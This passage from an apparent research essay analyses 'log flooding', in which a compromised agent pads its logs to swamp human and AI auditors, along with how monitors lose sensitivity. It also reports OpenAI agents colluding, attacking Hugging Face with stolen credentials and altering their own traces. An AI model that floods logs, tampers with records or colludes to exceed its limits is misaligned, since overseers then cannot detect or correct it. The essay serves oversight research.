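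They also proved a result that explains why the budgets matter so much. Suppose the defender uses $x$ extra inspections whenever the backlog exceeds some threshold by $x$ alerts. Each extra inspection then answers an extra alert, so as long as ordinary fluctuations stay below the threshold, an attacker with no more extra alerts than the defender has extra inspections runs out first. An attacker with 4,800 more can win by sending 2,400 extra alerts an hour for 14 hours, or 33,600 in all. The defender uses all 28,800 extra inspections, and the regular analysts probably have time for no more than about 590 of the remaining alerts. That leaves about 4,210 alerts waiting, just short of the four-hour limit, and the defender has no extra inspections left. The proof assumes that the analysts work at a constant rate, but the simulations, which allowed for absences, agreed with it.

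The ratio of the two budgets therefore determines the outcome. Skill matters mainly when the budgets are close, since the learned policy kept waits shorter than the simple rule did.

The hypothetical firm starts in a much worse position than the alert centre. Its agents write 50,000 entries a day and its auditor reads 500, so $\rho$ is 100 before any flood. If she tried to read everything in order, she would fall 49,500 entries further behind each day. She has to leave most of the log unread, so her coverage is $1/\rho$. The flood raises $\rho$ to 1,000. Even if she reads only consequential actions, $\rho$ is 2. Unlike the alert centre, the firm can't keep up by holding a small reserve for surges, because it has no spare capacity on an ordinary day.

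### The ratio for agents

Current prices give a rough idea of what an agent's entries cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written and $0.20 per million for rereading text the provider has cached. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens, reads 1,000 tokens of tool output and rereads 50,000 tokens of cached history in an average step. The step costs about 2.2 cents. At that rate, the firm's normal log costs $1,100 a day to produce, and the flood adds $9,900.

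Suppose the human auditor costs the firm $400 a day and reads 500 entries in that time. Each entry then costs 80 cents to read, about 36 times what it cost the agent to write. Reading the whole flood would take her 900 working days and cost $360,000. These figures are invented, but the gap is too wide for a cheaper auditor or a more expensive agent to close. Falling token prices widen it further. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* attributes the falling prices mainly to competition between the leading developers.

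An AI auditor using the same model would spend about 1.1 cents, half as much as the agent, to read a 1,100-token entry once and write a 50-token verdict. Most monitors need more context. The one in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used between 3,600 and 4,700 tokens per step, about 90% of them input. At the prices above, 4,000 tokens in that proportion would cost about 4.5 cents, twice what the agent spent.

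The way a monitor reads a trace also affects how quickly a flood drives up its costs. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compare a monitor that reads each message once with one that rereads the whole trace whenever a new message arrives. For $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each, the two monitors read

$$\ell N \quad\text{and}\quad \ell\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

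tokens. With 100 messages of 500 tokens, that is 50,000 tokens for the first monitor and about 2.5 million for the second. If filler makes the trace ten times as long, the first monitor's reading grows tenfold and the second's about a hundredfold. Pramod and colleagues add that the gap is smaller in practice, partly because monitors need not give a verdict after every message.

The agent has the same problem, because it also rereads its history at every step. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of a coding agent's work, even though cached text is steeply discounted. An agent that put all its filler into one long trace would make its own steps more and more expensive. It could avoid this by dividing the filler among sub-agents with short histories, but then a monitor that read each trace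 separately would also save money.

Checking an agent's work already costs less than the work itself in some systems. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), four AI critics added about $0.14 to each attempt at a task, compared with $0.48 for the agent's work, including revisions. But the critics were looking for mistakes, and finding deliberately hidden harm may take more reading. The cost of checking can also fall substantially. Anthropic's system for detecting policy violations in its models' output once added 23% to the cost of running them, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky.

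Producing records clearly takes less effort than reading them when people do the reading, but not always when AI systems do. The agent still has an advantage if the log records events below the level of its own tool calls, such as each file that a program opens, because one call can then produce thousands of entries with almost no effort. An auditor who groups entries by the call that caused them wastes much less effort on this filler.

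Owners also pay to keep the log. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractical for a bank to store and process a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use. In a survey of more than 300 firms reported in Apica's *The Agentic AI Telemetry Crisis* (2026), 69% said they spent more on observability (collecting and analysing such data) for agents than on computing. Apica sells software for managing this data, so it has an interest in a high figure. Srikumar and Nguyen advise firms to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily and to stop logging every step. This would save money and leave less to read, but the log would be incomplete, and an agent that learned which steps went unrecorded could exploit them.

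### Whether a flood shows up in the bill

Filler costs money, so the owner might notice a flood on the bill even if the auditor misses it. Firms watch these bills. Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs* reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and now limits employees to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool. Uber introduced the limit to save money, but a limit like this also caps the filler an agent can produce.

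Other firms would notice the spending too late. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey in which 21% of enterprises could not stop such spending in real time. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief executive was out at dinner when he caught the waste. At 2.2 cents a step, $1,000 would pay for about 45,000 filler entries, nearly as many as the hypothetical firm's agents normally write in a day.

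A high bill is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model 2,700 times on five coding tasks. Cost closely tracked the number of steps, so extra steps should raise the bill. But repeated runs with identical instructions typically varied in cost by a factor of 1.34. Smékal also used one cheap trial run to predict what a new task would cost under other settings. The typical error was 36%, and the predictions had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of cases. An alarm set at that level would still flag about one honest case in ten.

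Bai and colleagues found even more variation. On average, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others. In the expensive runs, agents also went back to view and edit the same files more often. An agent that rereads files to pad its log would look much like an honest agent struggling with its task.

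The bill is most useful for detecting very large floods. The 450,000 filler entries would raise the hypothetical firm's daily costs from $1,100 to $11,000, and someone would surely ask why. If the compromised agent only doubled its usual 250 entries, the extra $5.50 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A flood that small would barely help the agent against an auditor who samples the whole firm's log, because it would make the log only 0.5% longer. But if the auditor reads a fixed number of entries from each agent, the extra entries would halve her coverage of the compromised agent.

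## How human auditors perform under volume

A flood of log entries can reduce both the share an auditor reads (coverage) and her ability to tell harmful entries from harmless ones (sensitivity). The loss of coverage is simple arithmetic, but the loss of sensitivity depends on how people behave when they search a lot of harmless material for something rare. Psychologists have studied this kind of search since the 1940s, mostly with pictures and signals, but the most direct test involving an AI agent was in 2026.

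### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans, replacing manual approval. In auto mode, an AI classifier blocks actions that look risky and allows the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

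The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did not make up for the classifier's weaknesses. They blocked about 15% of the commands that it caught but only 5% of those that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

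Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If the command appeared at a similar time in every session, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were also the ones working fastest, and their haste could explain part of the drop.

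Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify changing its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and they would not have lost a database if they made a mistake. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The gap of 800 commands to 6 is too wide for these problems to reverse, but developers working on their own projects might well block more than 13.6%.

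Approving prompts also differs from reading logs. Someone answering a prompt is trying to get other work done, and approving is the quickest way to continue. A log auditor's job is to look for harm, and she can take her time and see what happened next, so one might expect her sensitivity to be higher. But the commands in the experiment were plainly dangerous, while a harmful log entry may look like any other payment. The human auditors in the sabotage study described earlier were looking for wrongdoing and still usually missed its main mechanism.

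Figures from real use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. The ways users avoid the prompts are more revealing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which put the approval rate at 93%, calls the problem "approval fatigue".

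Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to either mode, so differences in their work may account for some of this gap.

### Attention over time

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and pressed a key when they saw it take an occasional double step. Within the first half hour of a two-hour watch, they began to miss more of these double steps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The drop among Anthropic's testers looks similar, though it could also be habit, since a person who has seen 50 harmless prompts may press "approve" before reading the next one.

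Mackworth's signals lasted a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes tasks with such brief signals from screening, in which an expert studies an image for as long as she likes. Reading a stored log is more like screening, because the entries don't disappear. Watching agents' actions scroll past live is closer to Mackworth's task.

*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on why people fall for deceptive messages, says that the vigilance decrement may make people more susceptible but that this needs more research. Its evidence on workload is stronger. In one study it covers, employees who felt overworked were more likely to click the link in a simulated phishing email. In another, people who regularly handled large volumes of email paid less attention when judging a message.

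### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 observers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half of the pictures contained a tool, observers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture contained none. In a later experiment with realistic X-rays of luggage, misses rose from 20% to 46% when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%.

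Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in people who had just qualified as screeners (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images arrived among their ordinary clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common (summarised in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). The images were the same, so the difference cannot come from some cancers being harder to see.

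Most experiments use targets that are far more common than harmful log entries. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied rarer targets using millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by a similar number of percentage points.

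A standard model separates two reasons why an observer might miss a target. The quantity $d'$ measures how well she can tell targets from harmless items, and the criterion $c$ measures how much evidence she wants before she reports one. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$P(\text{reports a target}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

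Psychologists call $d'$ "sensitivity", but the sensitivity that multiplies an auditor's coverage is the first of these probabilities and depends on both quantities.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Suppose an auditor with a $d'$ of 3 reads 1,000 entries, of which 10 are harmful. With a criterion of 0.02, she catches about nine of the ten and wrongly flags 63 harmless entries. With a criterion of 0.98, she catches seven and wrongly flags about seven. The stricter criterion saves her about 56 needless investigations, but she misses two or three more harmful entries. An auditor who has to investigate every entry she flags therefore has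 a good reason to become stricter as harm becomes rarer.

Laboratory figures may overstate the effect for auditors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after every search whether they had been right, and auditors rarely get such prompt feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Its 60 participants each made 1,420 searches for a T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The evidence relies on self-reports from a very dull task. The explanation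 still matters to firms, because shorter shifts should help an auditor whose mind wanders but would do less for one who has come to require too much evidence before flagging an entry.

At the hypothetical firm, the five harmful actions make up 0.01% of the log before the flood and 0.001% after it. An auditor who reads entries at random after the flood has fewer chances to see a harmful action and may be less likely to recognise one. If she reads only consequential actions, 0.5% of the entries she reads are harmful, with or without the filler. Filtering therefore protects both her chances of seeing a harmful action and her ability to recognise it.

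### Rare attacks and false alarms

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the low-prevalence effect in security work. Each participant did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. A heavier workload cannot explain the result, because everyone handled the same number of emails. However, three attacks is a small sample for estimating any one person's accuracy.

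Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become worse at spotting the attacks that get through as automatic filters stop more attacks. They also consider using this effect against an opponent by deliberately making attacks rare in what the opponent sees. An agent does much the same when it pads its log with harmless entries, which makes harmful ones rarer in what the auditor reads.

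Alert fatigue is a related problem, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many have been false. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, illustrates it with a hospital emergency room. A nurse responds to every alarm on her first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. The example is drawn from experience and includes no measured rates. Ordinary filler sets off no alarms, so an auditor reading a raw log may be bored rather than fatigued by alerts. But an analyst who sees only flagged entries would suffer alert fatigue if the agent chose filler that triggered the flags, as in "squealing".

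### How much a tired auditor catches

Suppose the firm's auditor reads 400 of the day's 1,000 consequential actions and spends the rest of her time on the entries around them. Her coverage is 40%. If her sensitivity matched that of Anthropic's testers early in a session, her chance of catching a particular harmful action would be

$$0.40 \times 0.17 = 6.8\%$$

and if it matched theirs after 50 prompts, it would be

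$$0.40 \times 0.05 = 2\%$$

These sensitivities are borrowed for illustration; nobody measured them on people reading logs. If there are five harmful actions and each catch is independent, the auditor has about a 30% chance of catching at least one in the first case and about 10% in the second.

Her coverage is the same in both cases, so a manager who tracked only the number of entries she read would see no difference. At 17% sensitivity, reading 118 actions would give her the same chance of catching a given action as reading 400 at 5%. A more realistic day might start at 17% for the first 50 actions and continue at 5% for the other 350. Her average sensitivity would then be 6.5%, and her chance of catching a given action 2.6%. Eight auditors who read 50 actions each would raise that chance back to 6.8% with the same total reading, provided each starts fresh.

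### Fewer decisions, more scrutiny

Brandwine argues that people who approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Other security executives also see limits to human review. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Emma Smith of Vodafone says that it is not a long-term solution for large operations, and Francis deSouza of Google Cloud says that it is too slow against attacks by AI agents.

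According to Anthropic's figures, users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan requires a single decision about something the user cares about, and users evidently read it. People may judge a few large decisions well even if they are poor at approving hundreds of small steps.

But the 39% figure does not measure how well users detect harm. People often reject a plan without suspecting the agent, because they want the work done differently. A compromised agent could also present an innocent plan, get it approved and then do something else. Reviewing plans is therefore a good way to correct an honest agent, but the firm still has to check what the agent did.

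The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after a series of outages, Amazon began to require a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level staff. Senior engineers understand the code better than testers in a study do and have more reason to care about it. However, because the rule covers all such changes, the engineers may face the long queue of routine approvals that Brandwine warns about if AI writes more of the code.

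Brandwine's alternative is to hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for whatever it does, even when nobody approved each step. This gives employees a reason to be careful about the access they grant. Amazon's logs record the name of the employee an agent acted for, so an auditor knows whom to ask about a harmful action, but the name does not help her find the action.

Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggested to IT Brew that a firm could log an AI's decisions, have a person judge whether they would have decided the same way, and remove the person once agreement approached 100%. But most decisions are easy, so agreement can be high even if the AI misses dangerous requests. If reviewers approve 97% of requests, a program that approves everything will agree with them 97% of the time. The firm needs to know how often the AI and the reviewer each catch dangerous requests,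 and ordinary work contains too few of them to measure this.

### Planted test cases

A firm can solve that problem by planting harmful cases of its own and counting how many the auditor catches, as airports already do. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. Many countries require this system. When the screener spots the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

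A firm could put planted entries in the auditor's reading queue but not in the agent log, so that the log stays accurate. It would also have to tell the auditor about each planted entry before she froze a real supplier's account because of it.

The results estimate her sensitivity. If she catches a share $s$ of $n$ planted cases, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

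If an auditor catches 3 of 20 planted cases, her estimated sensitivity is 15% with a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show whether her true rate is closer to 17% or to 5%. With 100 cases, the error falls to less than 4 points. Anthropic's experiment gave each tester one planted case, which is enough for a good estimate of the average but gives very little information about any one tester. The estimate also applies only to harm that resembles the planted cases, so a firm that plants obvious thefts will overestimate its auditor's sensitivity.

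Planted cases can also improve detection. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters while a camera tracked their eyes. They found 68.0% of the targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% when a quarter of the displays were planted cases with feedback. They improved mainly because they looked sooner at shapes resembling the planted targets. In a further experiment, planted cases without feedback also helped, but only with the target the researchers planted often.

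In another of their experiments, every planted case contained the same one of the two targets, and participants got no better at finding the other. Similarly, an auditor who often sees planted payments to fake suppliers may get better at noticing those payments but not at noticing an improper grant of access. A compromised agent's best choice would be a kind of harm that the firm never plants. The firm should therefore vary its cases widely, although the auditor will see each kind less often as the firm plants more kinds.

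Planted cases also take up review time. Suppose the firm's auditor can read 500 of the 1,000 consequential actions, and her sensitivity matches the students', at 68.0% without planted cases and 75.6% with them. Without planted cases, her chance of catching a given harmful action is 0.50 × 0.680, or 34%. If a quarter of what she reads is planted, she reads only 375 real actions, and the chance falls to 0.375 × 0.756, or 28%. With an improvement of that size, planting raises her chance only if planted cases make up less than about 10% of her reading. An auditor whose sensitivity has fallen to 5% has more to gain. If planted cases brought it back to 17%, her chance would rise from 2.5% to 6.4%, but this assumes a far larger improvement than that of the students, who started from a much higher level.

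Other studies give mixed results. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes research in which airport screeners worked through several sets of bags, one of which contained many threats. They detected threats better in that set, and the improvement lasted when threats became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their study used letters that were easy to tell apart, and real log entries may not be.

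An alternative to planting cases is to add a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. For log auditors with a fixed budget, though, a second reader halves the number of entries they can cover. If two independent readers each have sensitivity $s$, together they catch a harmful entry that they read with probability $2s - s^2$. With half the coverage, their overall chance of catching one is proportional to $s - s^2/2$, which is less than the $s$ they would achieve by reading different entries. A second reader makes more sense for a small set of actions that the firm already intends to read in full.

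## Whether AI auditors remove the limit

A human auditor reads only a small part of a large log and tends to recognise less of the harm in it as the volume grows. An AI auditor could read the whole log without tiring. If it also recognised harm well enough, the problem of log flooding would go away as firms handed the reading over to AI systems.

### The case for letting AI read everything

An AI monitor already examines 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents that OpenAI's staff use, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by one of the company's researchers. The monitor has access to everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and the more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. AI auditors also seem less prone to fatigue than people, since the classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment did as well late in a session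 as it did earlier.

The price of reading is falling too. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cost $10 per million tokens read, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, costs $8, according to the Anthropic price list used for the earlier cost estimates. At the 1.1 cents per entry in those estimates, an AI auditor could read the hypothetical firm's normal log for $550 a day, and the flood would add $4,950. If a monitor needed more context for each entry and cost four times as much, reading the entire flooded log would still cost only about $22,000, compared with $400,000 for human auditors.

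An AI auditor that reads the entire log has 100% coverage, so the chance of catching a harmful action depends only on the auditor's sensitivity. A flood can then succeed only by lowering that sensitivity or by causing more alarms than people can handle.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and how hard it was to find out.

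The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 traces, many millions of tokens long, and a copy of the storage area that the agents had used as a message board. The storage area held about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million belonged to the message board. Most of the message board entries were fragments of files, and once reassembled, the entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. If the traces averaged 3 million tokens, one person working full time would need almost a century to read them all once.

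The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and often directed large groups of sub-agents. This used roughly $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to the model), or about $300 per trace. The investigators also read many messages and parts of traces themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts.

There is no known evidence that the agents created this volume to conceal anything. They were sharing files and ideas for cheating on the test. Log flooding also requires an intact record, and some of the agents had altered small parts of their own traces. The case is still a good example of what volume does to an audit with expert staff and a large budget.

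The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. An early search for deception missed the altered traces. The investigators came across some of them in follow-up work, then searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96.

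Sol's reports also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent they described. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. This bias is harder to spot than missing data because an account can mislead even when every detail in it is accurate.

The investigators also worried that Sol might mislead them deliberately. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running Sol, and they had cooperated in activity they knew was out of bounds. The investigators did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

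The investigators thought that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they did not have enough time, and they judged that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Having AI do the reading made the findings less certain.

The investigators had a harder task than most auditors because they wanted to know how and why hundreds of agents had cooperated. A firm's auditor may only need to know whether an agent attacked someone. OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible for such a conspicuous attack, although OpenAI made the judgement after it knew what had happened. The conclusion is less reassuring for something harder to notice, such as a single improper payment.

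### How an AI auditor reads a long record

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of 1 million tokens, enough for about 900 log entries of 1,100 tokens each. The hypothetical firm's normal log would fill 55 such windows, and the flooded log would fill 550. An AI auditor therefore has to divide the log, and any way of dividing it can lose an entry.

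If a whole trace fits in the context window, an AI auditor can read all the evidence in one pass, including instructions from the start of the run that make a later payment improper. However, the auditor may give too little weight to one entry among hundreds.

Chunking means splitting the record into pieces and judging each separately. Less text then distracts the auditor from a harmful entry, but the auditor cannot connect evidence from different pieces. If one piece contains a spending limit and another contains a payment that exceeds it, both may look harmless.

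The auditor can also summarise each piece, read the summaries together, and summarise those again if they are still too long. This keeps some connection between the pieces but discards most of the detail. A 2,000-token summary of a full window has only about two tokens for each entry, so it will probably leave out a payment that looks routine. If each round of summarising keeps the crucial detail with probability $r$, the chance that it survives $k$ rounds is

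$$r^k$$

When $r$ is 0.9, a detail has a 73% chance of surviving three rounds. A reader of the final summary cannot tell that anything is missing without checking the original entries.

*Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* describes a small experiment in which GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 553 traces of up to 150,000 tokens. It read each trace in a single pass and then in chunks of 20 messages, where the most suspicious chunk set the trace's score. In three categories, chunking caught about 93%, 86% and 45% of the cases that the single pass had missed. It helped only slightly with sabotage, and both methods missed all 70 cases in two other categories.

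The same model had found every planted fact in a standard test of its million-token window. Finding a specific fact is apparently much easier than recognising deception, so a model with a large context window may not be able to audit everything that fits in it.

Chunking can also produce more false alarms. If the auditor wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability $f$, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a trace of $K$ harmless chunks is

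$$1-(1-f)^K$$

If $f$ is 1%, this is about 10% for 10 chunks and 63% for 100. The chunked monitor in the experiment raised no false alarms, so the problem may be small when harmless work looks clearly harmless. But a flood that makes a trace ten times as long gives the auditor ten times as many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Accuracy in longer records

The most direct evidence on flooding comes from *Classifier Context Rot*, in which Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors of coding agents. They combined traces in which an agent disabled a firewall with harmless traces from real coding sessions. With 800,000 tokens of added benign activity, the models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often. This meets the earlier definition of log flooding because the filler lowered the monitor's chance of catching the harm even though the monitor read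 everything.

The practical effect depends on how often a monitor misses harm in short traces. If it misses 1% of dangerous actions, doubling that rate is tolerable, but a thirtyfold increase brings it to 30%. Martin and Roger adjusted their instructions to each model to keep false alarms on clean traces below 2%, but did not measure the exact rates. Comparing one model across trace lengths is therefore more reliable than comparing different models.

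*Classifier Context Rot* reports that several remedies helped monitors. They usually caught more when they reasoned for longer, and checking a trace at several points during the run caught actions while they were still recent. Repeated reminders to look for harm helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Models did worst on actions in the middle of a trace, so a firm that tests its monitor should vary the position of the harm. Additional training improved an older model, GPT-4.1, mainly on attacks very similar to those in the training data.

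Long records can also make an auditor suspicious of everything. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had seven Claude models rate traces of an agent paying a user's debts on a scale from 1 (least suspicious) to 5. They measured the difference between the average scores of malicious and benign traces:

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless traces almost disappeared in traces longer than 50,000 tokens. When both kinds score equally high, an auditor can't use a high score to tell them apart.

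Yang and colleagues recovered much of the gap by having one model extract the relevant facts into a short list and another judge only the list. Sonnet 4.5 then kept a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in the longest traces. The weakest model gained little on the more complex kinds, and in some cases the list's neutral wording hid the signs that a pattern was malicious. They also wrote separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation, which a firm can do only for harms it has thought of.

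Length also makes it harder to find where a run went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the individual steps of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of traces, their accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 percentage points in judging individual steps and by about 11 to 22 in finding the first error. The leading models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that do the work. Their performance generally fell as the information they had to handle grew more complex, though better methods of managing context helped.

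Newer models handle long inputs better. Anthropic, in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, describes Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens. Agentpedia, a secondary source that cites Anthropic's documentation, reports results for GraphWalks, which tests how well a model traces links through a large network. When the test grew from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 17.8 points, from 85.9 to 68.1, while the newer Mythos 5's score still fell 11.7 points, from 91.1 to 79.4. But tracing links is quite different from judging whether a payment is proper.

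Even if an AI auditor reads long records imperfectly, a firm can measure how the auditor's accuracy changes with length and split records into pieces short enough for it to audit well. Adding filler then creates more pieces and makes the audit more expensive, but does not necessarily make the auditor miss more. Harm that can be recognised only by connecting distant entries remains difficult to detect.

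### When the auditor misses what is in front of it

AI auditors also make mistakes on very short records. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models whether an assistant had given one customer's information to another. Each case contained only a request and a reply. Xu used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that a monitor blocks and the share of harmless replies that it approves, so guessing scores 50%. No monitor that sees a single trace can do better than

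$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ describe how likely each possible trace is in a harmless run and in a leak. The distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0 when the two kinds of run produce identical traces and 1 when their traces never overlap.

When the leaked value was as plausible as the correct one, the distance was 0 and the models scored about 50%, the best possible result. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100% on this version, but the models averaged 60.9%. When Xu told them to check whether the value suited the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

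The models in this test, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones, so the scores may be out of date. The large improvement from a single instruction is more informative. Wijk and colleagues saw something similar when their general search for deception missed tampering that a specific search then found. An AI auditor that reviews everything can still often miss a kind of harm that nobody has told it to look for.

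### What automated log analysis needs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators must analyse logs because a final score does not show how an agent achieved it. An agent may have found the answers online, failed because of a broken tool, or done something dangerous along the way. Their analysis of a customer-service test found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they excluded these, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

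They recommend that evaluators start with a specific question and make sure the log contains what they need to answer it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a more detailed guide, also starts with the purpose of the analysis. Kirgis and colleagues then advise evaluators to write explicit criteria for the behaviour they are looking for, compare an AI judge's labels with human labels on traces not used to develop the criteria, and measure how the behaviour relates to success or failure.

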